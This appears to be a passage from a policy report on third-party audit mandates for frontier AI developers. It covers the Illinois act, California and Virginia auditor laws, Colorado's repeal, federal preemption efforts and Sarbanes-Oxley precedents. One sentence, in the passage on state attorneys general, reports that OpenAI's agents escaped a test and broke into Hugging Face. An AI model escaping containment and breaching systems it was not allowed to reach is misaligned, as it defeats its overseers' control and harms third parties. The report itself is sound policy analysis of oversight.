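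The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and, where applicable, recommend improvements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on it, their conflicts of interest and the kind of information they reviewed.

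The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not expressly entitle the auditor to test the models, so an auditor could rely entirely on documents and interviews. That may be enough to establish whether the company followed its procedures, but the auditor would learn little about whether the procedures work.

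Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. But the company chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year. The auditor needs no licence, and the act sets no waiting period before a member of the audit team takes a job at the company. It is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count as a financial interest, which could matter a great deal if the big accounting firms enter the market.

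#### What the public and the state can see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

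The state has no express right to the unredacted audit report. If officials ask for access, the company must give them the report "with redactions". The drafters exempted any unredacted copy that reaches the state from public records requests, but they did not say how officials would obtain one. An attorney general would presumably have to demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit.

The act also has no deadline for finishing an audit. A company has to hire an auditor each year from 2028, but its 30 days to publish start only when it receives the report, so the first reports could appear in late 2028 or in 2029.

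#### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. A large developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Each later violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million, which is at most 0.6 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. The emergency management agency can separately fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its ownership details.

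### Who supported the Illinois act

The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. All five senators who voted against it were Republicans (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), but most Republican senators did not vote against it. This is a good sign for the law's durability, because agencies and programmes have been most at risk when the other party takes power, and neither party in the state has made opposing this law a cause.

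OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. So did Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the text, though its policy director, Scott Wisor, wanted outside evaluators to judge whether models were ready for release. The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The Trump administration generally opposes state laws of this kind.

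In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audit clause an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. But the clause applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would spare nearly all of those he described. TechNet, a group of technology executives, made the better objection that private auditors would be making highly subjective judgments without any national standards or certification. The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no agreed standards yet.

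CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, kept the audit requirement after concluding that both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the audits. Legislators then amended the bill to meet concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency management agency. They specified auditors' qualifications and how companies could protect confidential material, delayed the start of the main duties from 2027 to 2028, and made clear that citizens could not sue.

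These concessions probably helped produce the lopsided votes, but they also left enforcement to one elected official. Two of the companies the act regulates most heavily endorsed it, which suggests that it requires little beyond what they already do. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Capitol News Illinois that many of the requirements are modest for a technology of this scale. California and New York, by contrast, both dropped audit clauses from their own frontier AI laws before settling the final texts.

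### California and Virginia

California passed two bills on AI auditors in 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote one of them, SB 813, which his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. But the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require anyone who develops or uses AI to hire an auditor.

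SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide, by 1 January 2028, how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is a private assessor that the state has recognized as expert in judging the risks of AI systems. The agency must write criteria for competence and independence, and a procedure for suspending or removing an IVO. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

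Earlier drafts of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let approved private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later draft would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. Legislators removed both provisions. In the final text, an audit that meets the state's standards counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't settle it. The loss of the presumption matters for durability because it would have given developers a strong reason to buy assessments and defend the scheme, and the final text gives them a much weaker one.

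The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes stricter independence rules than those in Illinois. Auditors may not review systems they helped to build, or seek a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone who had significant responsibility for the audited work at the company within the past year can't join the audit team. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for the company for a year after the audit, but the final version bars this only during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's existing rules instead if they meet the applicable standards.

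Virginia's HB 797 requires even less. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should develop a framework for IVOs and, if so, whether a state agency could license them. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. The two chambers passed the measure and its Senate companion bill by 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

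Only Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited, and it has no system for recognizing auditors. California is creating such a system but doesn't require anyone to use the auditors it recognizes. A later law could connect the two, for example by requiring Illinois developers to hire only registered auditors, but neither legislature has passed one.

### Why an audit duty might outlast an agency

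Supporters of private audits can argue from four premises that the audits will last. The table applies each premise to two other arrangements to help show whether it depends on the statute or on the private auditor.

| Premise | A public testing office with its own statute | Private audits that a president requires by order | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the duty takes a legislature | Also true | False | The statute |
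| The work continues without appropriations | Usually false | Also true | Private provision |
| Auditors and compliance staff defend the duty | True only of compliance staff | True while the order lasts | Private provision |
| Companies that have paid to comply want stability | True if the office can make binding rules | Weaker, since the next president may cancel the order | The statute |

#### Ending the duty takes a legislature

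CAISI's name, mission and director changed without a vote in Congress. By contrast, an Illinois governor who wanted to abolish the audit duty would need a repeal bill from two chambers that recently voted for the duty by wide margins. The premise that a law is harder to undo is the firmest of the four, but it is not a reason to prefer private auditors, since Congress could also protect a public testing office by law.

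The best objection is that opponents may not need to repeal the law to weaken it. Only the attorney general can sue a company that ignores the audit duty, so if one person decided not to sue, nearly all of the legal pressure would disappear. The CFPB's acting director could drop cases even though the agency had a detailed statute.

A law requiring private audits can still have an effect if the attorney general does nothing to enforce it, whereas no testing happens if the head of a public testing office does nothing. Companies still have a legal duty to hire an auditor, and many large ones will obey a clear law even when they don't expect a lawsuit, because their lawyers will advise them to and they know that a new attorney general may decide to enforce it.

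#### The work continues without appropriations

Developers pay for their own audits, so audit funding grows as more companies pass the Illinois revenue threshold. CAISI's budget has stayed flat while the number of models it might test has grown.

Enforcement still takes public money. Illinois divides the cost of administering the act among large developers through fees, and can recover past deficits the same way, but the legislature normally has to appropriate state money before an agency can spend it. California's registry has the same weakness, because auditors' fees go into a fund that the agency can use only "upon appropriation by the Legislature".

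The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would owe $100,000 a year, which a small specialist firm might not be able to afford. The state would then have to pay part of the cost from general taxes or run a cheaper registry.

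Requiring auditors to register can also make the supply of auditors depend on an agency's budget. After January 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers. If a later legislature gave the agency no money to register anyone, new auditors could be shut out even though companies were willing to pay them. Illinois avoids this risk because its auditors don't need state approval, but that also leaves it with no easy way to exclude bad ones.

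#### Auditors and compliance staff defend the duty

Audit firms have paid work to protect, and the staff who prepare a company for its audit can argue inside the company for keeping the audit budget. Any binding regulation creates compliance staff, but firms that sell audits exist only when private companies do the auditing.

The AI auditing profession may be too small to have much influence, and too dependent on its clients to use that influence well. If ten companies passed the Illinois threshold, the law would require ten audits a year. A specialist firm with two of those companies as clients could lose half its income by offending one of them.

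Large accounting firms would be stronger allies. They already have lobbyists and can survive the loss of a client, and the special treatment of accountants in AB 1405 suggests that California legislators paid attention to the profession's concerns. But ten AI audits would be a tiny part of those firms' business. Some would probably earn more by advising AI companies than by auditing them, and would not lobby hard to keep the audits strict.

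So far the law's most visible defenders are organizations that don't sell audits. In a letter to AB 1405's author, the Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic funder and investor, praised the two California bills as a "thoughtful and durable framework". The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, offered suggestions on the Illinois text and testified for the California bills. Such groups may well oppose a repeal. But similar organizations also lobbied Congress for more money for CAISI, so this kind of support doesn't depend on having private auditors.

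#### Companies that have paid to comply want stability

A company that has written a framework, trained staff and set up reporting systems may prefer to keep the rules it knows. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill gives some support to this idea. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Vows to Sign AI Safety Bill* (2026) quotes a post in which the company welcomed the laws in Illinois, New York and California as the start of "a de facto national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, so a large developer can't easily avoid them. A public regulator with binding rules could give companies the same interest in stability. CAISI's voluntary agreements give them much less, because a company can leave without breaking the law.

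But OpenAI praised uniformity, and the audit is the largest difference between Illinois's law and those of the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as sharing a common template, to which Illinois adds the audit. If Illinois dropped the audit, a company that has invested in the template would lose little, and its obligations in the three states would match more closely. OpenAI also told Illinois senators that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety. If Congress offered one national law without an audit, a company could support it and still truthfully say that it wanted stability.

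If the law were repealed, a company would not recover the money it had spent setting up a compliance programme. But it has to pay for a new audit every year, so a repeal would save it money every year, however much it had already spent. This makes the fourth premise the weakest as an argument for audits in particular. The premise is also untested, because no developer has yet paid for an Illinois audit.

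One clause in the Illinois law ties the audit more closely to the rest of the law. California, New York and Illinois all let developers comply with an approved federal standard instead of the state's own rules, but Illinois allows this only if the federal standard requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. Developers therefore can't avoid an audit by choosing the federal standard.

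### A hostile governor and attorney general

Suppose that in January 2031 Illinois gets a new governor and a new attorney general who both dislike the act, while the legislature leaves it in place. Voters elect the two separately, so this would take two election results. By then the largest developers should have hired auditors for 2028, 2029 and 2030.

| Change they might want | Could they make it alone? | Who could object |
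|---|---|---|
| Stop suing companies that skip the audit | Yes | Legislators, safety groups, companies that still pay for audits |
| Stop reading the audit reports or asking questions about them | Yes | Auditors and safety groups, if they find out |
| Reduce the agency's annual safety report to a formality | Yes, but the agency has to produce one | Legislators, who receive it |
| Accept weaker federal rules in place of the act | Only if they stretch the act's conditions | Legislators, and perhaps someone with the right to sue |
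| Cancel the duty to hire an auditor | No | Legislators, whose vote they would need |
| Excuse companies from publishing the reports | No, but they could ignore violations | Anyone who looks for a report and can't find one |
| Let companies discard old reports | No, but they could fail to check | Employees who know about it |

The attorney general could do the most damage by not enforcing the act. This would require no announcement, and courts rarely order a prosecutor to bring a particular case. The act gives auditors, rival companies and citizens no right to sue in the attorney general's place. It leaves existing remedies alone, so people with claims under other laws, such as investors whom a company misled about its safety practices, would keep them. But few could use those claims to force a company to hire an auditor.

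The governor could weaken the audit requirement mainly through the emergency management agency, which maintains the list of federal laws, regulations and guidance documents that developers can follow instead of the act. The Illinois General Assembly required any listed document to impose comparable audits, so a voluntary federal accord shouldn't qualify. An agency head who wanted to help the companies might list one anyway. Developers could then declare that they were following it and claim to have met the state's requirements, and it is unclear who would have the right to challenge the listing in court.

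Employees would be better placed than outsiders to expose a company that broke the rules. The Illinois act protects staff responsible for catastrophic risk when they report violations to the state, federal authorities or certain managers. It also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith. If the attorney general showed no interest, a whistleblower could therefore report to a federal office, although no federal office enforces the Illinois law.

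The companies' response is harder to predict. If a company skipped all four audits during the officials' term, and the next attorney general could sue over every year and counted each missed audit as one violation, it would owe at most $10 million. That includes up to $1 million for the first missed audit and $3 million for each of the other three. The total is at most half a percent of the company's revenue over the period. If it saw an even chance of such a lawsuit, the expected penalty would be up to $5 million, or $1.25 million per audit. It would expect to save money by skipping audits that cost more than that, and nobody yet knows what a frontier audit will cost. Time limits on lawsuits could reduce the risk further.

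But companies would also have a reputational reason to continue the audits. The first three reports would be on the company's website, so customers and journalists would notice when a fourth didn't appear. Outsiders can't easily detect such a gap at CAISI, which has never published most of its evaluations. A developer that had advertised its clean audits might continue them for commercial reasons, but one with a bad report to hide would have a strong reason to stop, so audits would be most likely to end at the companies that most needed them.

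An attorney general elected in 2034 could resume enforcement at once. Developers must keep each unredacted audit report while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, so reports from the years without enforcement should still exist. But if developers had skipped the audits, there would be no reports, and the specialist audit firms might have closed or found other work.

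## How an audit law can be repealed, delayed or preempted

The Illinois legislature could repeal or postpone the state's audit requirement before the first audit takes place, Congress could override it, and the Trump administration could challenge it in court. Opponents therefore have options besides waiting for an attorney general who won't enforce it. Other state AI laws have already met this kind of opposition, and Colorado's AI law lost most of its content before it took effect.

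### Colorado's act, postponed and then replaced

Colorado became the first state with a comprehensive AI law on 17 May 2024, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The act covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, health care, housing or insurance. Companies using them would have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact, chiefly to prevent discrimination. The act did not require an outside auditor, but like an audit mandate, it obliged companies to pay for an examination of their own systems.

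The duties in Colorado's act were due to start in February 2026. Industry criticized the act heavily, Lowenstein Sandler notes, and legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend it, according to Ballard Spahr (2026). In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, they moved the start to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both challenged the act in federal court. On 27 April 2026 the court issued a temporary restraining order that barred the state from enforcing the act while the case proceeded, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The order did not settle whether the act was valid, and Colorado replaced the act before the court reached that question.

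Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), less than seven weeks before the original duties were due to take effect. The new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, and Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes it as concentrating on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It is stricter in places, as it has no exemption for small businesses that use AI and voids contract clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto someone else. But it drops the impact assessments, the part of the old act that most resembled an audit.

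Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers throughout, so a change of government did not cause any of this. Polis signed both acts. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both and told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and perhaps ahead of its time. A switch of party was one of the clearest signs of danger in the research on federal agencies, but it would not have predicted what happened in Colorado.

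Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal and replacement to worries about overregulation, which led the state to set up a bipartisan committee whose recommendations became the new law. The signs of those worries it lists include the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay its own AI Act. The EU agreed to the delay only in the month of the repeal, so the earlier proposal to delay is more likely to have had some influence.

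### Before anyone has complied

A law is easiest to undo between its signing and the first compliance deadline. Patashnik argues that reforms last because people make investments that they would lose if the reform ended. During this period, few people have made such investments, such as companies hiring auditors or auditors hiring staff. Opponents can quote alarming forecasts of compliance costs, and even if the true cost is modest, supporters cannot show this until the law is in operation.

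A start date also gives lobbyists a deadline. As it approaches, postponement is a natural compromise, because supporters keep their law on the books and opponents get relief. But a delay also gives opponents more time to change or repeal the law. The duties in Colorado's act were originally due to begin a few weeks into the 2026 regular legislative session, which runs from January to May. The five-month delay moved the start date past the end of the session, and legislators used the session to replace the act.

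The European Union has also moved to delay parts of its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital rules, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Goodwin, EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026, less than three months before the duties were due to begin.

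Most developers of high-risk systems can check their own compliance with the EU act. Some need an outside assessor, including makers of certain biometric systems and of products that already go through independent checks, such as medical devices. The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. That argument was reasonable, and it applies even more strongly to auditing frontier models.

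#### The gap before Illinois's first audit

Illinois's audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, almost eighteen months after the act was signed in July 2026. Colorado originally left about twenty months. The Illinois General Assembly will hold its entire 2027 session before the duty starts. The first audit reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029, so legislators could also debate the audits in the 2028 session without having seen a report.

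The act also requires developers to publish model reports and report incidents from January 2027, so they will have systems and staff in place before the audits start. That makes the whole act harder to repeal, but it does little to protect the audit clause, which legislators could remove on its own.

The most likely argument for delay is that audit standards are not ready, which worked in Europe. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but none yet exist for frontier AI. California's agency has until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, to decide how an assessor can qualify for state recognition. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption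 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A proposal in Illinois to wait a year for California's criteria would sound sensible and might be right, but it would also give opponents another legislative session to fight the law.

The Illinois audit duty has fewer likely opponents than Colorado's act, which reached employers, lenders, hospitals and schools, all of whom could complain to their local representatives. The Illinois duty applies to a handful of very large companies, two of which endorsed the bill, and the bill passed almost without opposition. An outright repeal before 2028 therefore seems unlikely, but a postponement seems much more plausible.

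### Four attempts in Congress

Since the spring of 2025, members of Congress have put forward four main proposals to preempt state AI laws.

| When | Vehicle | Effect on state laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year moratorium | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November to December 2025 | Annual defense bill | Override of most state AI laws | Negotiators left it out |
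| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Three-year freeze on state rules for AI development | The sponsors broke up the draft |
| July 2026 | Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act | No new duties on developers in three areas, including audits | One sponsor is rewriting it |

The moratorium threatened the states most when it was in the budget bill, because the House had already passed it and Senate Republicans needed no Democratic votes. The Senate voted to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Even so, the party that controlled Congress could not unite its own members on the question.

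Supporters then turned to the annual defense bill, which often carries unrelated measures. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that House Republican leaders were seeking support for preemption language by mid-November. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it and said supporters were looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called the failure the White House's second major defeat of the year and reported that an executive order was back under discussion.

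#### The three-year freeze

The third attempt, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June 2026, had a Democratic sponsor. It offered a freeze on state laws in return for new federal demands on the leading developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group immediately faulted the draft for doing too little about advanced AI. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze. They predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court to get state measures struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

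Even a three-year freeze, rather than a ten-year one, would have suited opponents of audits because of its timing. If Congress had enacted it in December 2026, it would have lasted until December 2029 and blocked the Illinois audits due in 2028 and 2029. The audit requirement would then have resumed before any company had complied with it. Temporary preemption would in effect have extended the period in which the law is weakest, and Illinois legislators could not have shortened it.

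#### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July 2026 according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), is narrower. Section 9 would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois act and the frontier laws of California and New York as targets.

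It is less clear whether the July wording would have covered Illinois's audit duty. Illinois enacted the duty before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, so the state could argue that the duty was not "new". A developer could reply that the duty had not yet started, and cite the sponsors' summary, though courts give such summaries less weight than the text of a statute. Illinois would have a better argument after 2028, once companies had been audited.

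The section would still let states apply their general laws, regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors, and set rules for what their own agencies buy. So a state that could no longer require every large developer to hire an auditor might still refuse to buy AI from a developer that hadn't hired one. Such a purchasing rule would reach only companies that wanted the state's business, though most large developers probably would want it.

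The bill would also create a federal audit requirement, so preemption would shift control of audits from the Illinois legislature to Congress and the Commerce Department rather than end them.

### After the November elections

The Democratic victory changed the direction of the bill. Trahan's outline of 19 November would make section 9 a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force, though the full text is not yet public. Lau and colleagues say that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. They also say the new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

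A federal floor would help Illinois only if someone decided that its law was more protective than the federal one. That comparison might not be simple, because one law could give auditors wider access while the other had stricter rules on conflicts of interest. If a federal agency made the comparison, a new administration might reach a different answer about the same state law.

From January, neither party can settle the matter alone. Trump can veto a floor, and overriding him would take at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate and, if Democrats hold 259 seats, 31 in the House. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomes this constraint in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) because it should force Congress towards lighter regulation. Republicans who want a ceiling need Democratic votes to pass it. In *Priorities And Prospects For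 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Speakers at the December panel were similarly doubtful. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, was not confident that a comprehensive law would pass in that time. Schruers expected Congress to do something, though perhaps not much. If Congress does nothing, the Illinois law stays in force.

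The outgoing Congress has until 3 January to pass preemption, and the annual defense bill is again the obvious vehicle. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, lists three measures restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment that congressional leaders had agreed to attach, but no preemption clause. That is encouraging for the states, though a clause could still be in the unpublished text. Separately, Obernolte hopes to pass an AI package before the new Congress meets, which leaves very little time.

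### What a president can do without Congress

Days after the 2025 defense bill failed to preempt state AI laws, Trump promised a "ONE RULE" executive order. In a post quoted by StateScoop, he argued that no company could be expected to get 50 approvals every time it wanted to do something. He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of BEAD, a federal broadband programme.

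An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause covers only the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes, along with the regulations that statutes authorize. The order binds federal officials, who can then challenge the state law in court, but a judge has to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

The administration's lawyers would have to find a conflict between an audit law and federal law. They might argue that Illinois's law burdens interstate commerce by regulating companies based elsewhere, or that it violates the First Amendment by forcing developers to publish statements about risk. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that governs how farmers in other states raise pigs for pork sold in California. The free-speech argument may be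 stronger against the duty to publish reports than against the duty to hire an auditor.

Congress's refusals to preempt don't help the administration either. When the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, several justices stressed that Congress had considered giving presidents that power and declined. Courts are wary, though, of reading much into failed bills.

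#### Broadband money

The order's threat to funding is easier to carry out than a lawsuit, because officials can hold back a grant at once and the state then has to sue to get it. The threat covers BEAD's "non-deployment" money, which is roughly what a state has left after paying to build networks. The condition may not be lawful, since Congress created BEAD to extend internet access, and officials generally need authority from Congress to add a condition about something else.

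The threat has not stopped states from legislating. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 even though Schruers's association asked the governor to veto it. Illinois and California passed their audit measures months after the order. These states have Democratic governors and had little political reason to yield.

In Utah, where Republicans govern, pressure from the White House worked much better. Fiefia's bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill. He says Utah legislators are also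 considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

#### The lawsuits and the two task forces

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the litigation task force on 9 January 2026. Broadband Breakfast's late November review of the federal campaign mentions no suits other than those xAI and the Justice Department brought over Colorado's act. Those suits led to the April restraining order but no decision on the merits, so the administration has yet to establish in court that a state AI law is preempted. The suits did contribute to the act's repeal by adding to the reasons Colorado legislators already had to rewrite it.

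On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its preemption statement, which would cover a law like the one Colorado had replaced seven weeks earlier.

The Justice Department's priorities have since widened. A memorandum of 13 October, which the department announced on 5 November, created a Super Intelligence Task Force and folded the earlier task force into it. Civil lawsuits are now only one of the group's many jobs, which National Law Review says include coordinating criminal cases, countering misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals, and advising on legislation. The department could bring fewer challenges to state laws because the staff have other work, or stronger ones because the group includes more of the department. The memorandum still favors policies that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", so the administration has not dropped its objection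 to state laws.

A new president in January 2029 could revoke Executive Order 14365 and drop any pending suits on the first day. By then, Illinois should have had a year of audits, unless a court or the legislature has stopped them.

### One national rule or many

The best-known argument for preemption is the cost of complying with different rules in every state. Schruers points to online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

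This argument has limited force against audits of frontier developers. Schruers worries most about small businesses, which the Illinois audit duty doesn't apply to, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to review three similar state laws. A better argument for preemption is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, people in Ohio have as much at stake as people in Illinois, but only Illinois voters chose the legislators who wrote the audit rules. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle such catastrophic risks.

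The states reply that Congress hasn't handled them. Fiefia calls states laboratories whose experiments can guide a later federal law, and thinks a three-year freeze is far too long for a technology that changes so fast. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then use ordinary conflict preemption rules to resolve any direct clash between state and federal duties, without a clause that overrides state laws in advance.

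In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight and continued state power, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists their demands, which include federal safety testing by experts, a government-led response to incidents with public findings, a ban on preemption, and authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules. The signatories included the attorneys general of Illinois, California and New York, whose frontier laws section 9 was meant to displace. The audit duty therefore currently has the support of Kwame Raoul, the Illinois attorney general, who would enforce it.

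If several states require audits, one legislature's repeal would leave the other duties in place, but Congress could preempt them all at once. Suppose three states required audits and each duty had an independent 5 percent yearly risk of repeal. The chance that at least one survived eight years would be 96 percent, compared with 85 percent for a single federal duty with a 2 percent yearly risk. If Congress also had a 2 percent chance each year of preempting all the state duties, the states' figure would drop to 82 percent, and adding more states could not raise it above 85 percent.

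The November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, so other states may soon pass audit laws like Illinois's. Congress could still preempt the Illinois law with a single act, unless that act sets only a minimum standard and treats the Illinois audit requirement as a stronger protection.

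## What older audit mandates show

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois act, but private audit requirements in other fields already have a track record. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made listed companies pay auditors to examine their financial controls. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The largest online platforms in the European Union published their first audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) at the end of 2024. All three requirements are still in force, but each has achieved less than its supporters hoped, mostly for reasons that have little to do with which party governs.

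Sarbanes-Oxley is the most useful of the three for comparing public and private examiners, because it uses both. Section 404(b) has private auditors check companies' controls, and another part of the act set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors. Since the same federal statute created the audit requirement and the board, having a statute can't explain why one has fared better than the other. The comparison is still rough, because the auditors and the board do different jobs and have different opponents.

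### How section 404(b) shrank

Under Section 404(a), a company's managers report each year on whether its internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate, are working. Under 404(b), the outside auditor examines the same controls and publishes an opinion on them. The House passed the final act 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0, so the audit requirement began with support at least as broad as the Illinois audit law has today.

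The cost soon eroded that support. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, estimated that companies would spend an average of about $91,000 a year on section 404, excluding auditors' fees. A 2005 survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million, including those fees. The surveyed companies were larger than average, so the comparison exaggerates the SEC's error, but it gave small companies a strong argument for delay.

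Larger companies had to comply from November 2004. Companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million originally had until 2005, but the SEC repeatedly postponed their date. In October 2009 it announced what it called the last postponement, to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2010. Five weeks after that date, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which permanently exempted these companies. Roughly 5,000 companies therefore never had the audit that the 2002 act required.

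| When | Who acted | Companies released from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2009 | SEC | Those with a float under $75 million, temporarily |
| July 2010 | Congress | The same companies, permanently |
| April 2012 | Congress | Newly listed companies with revenue under $1 billion, for up to five years |
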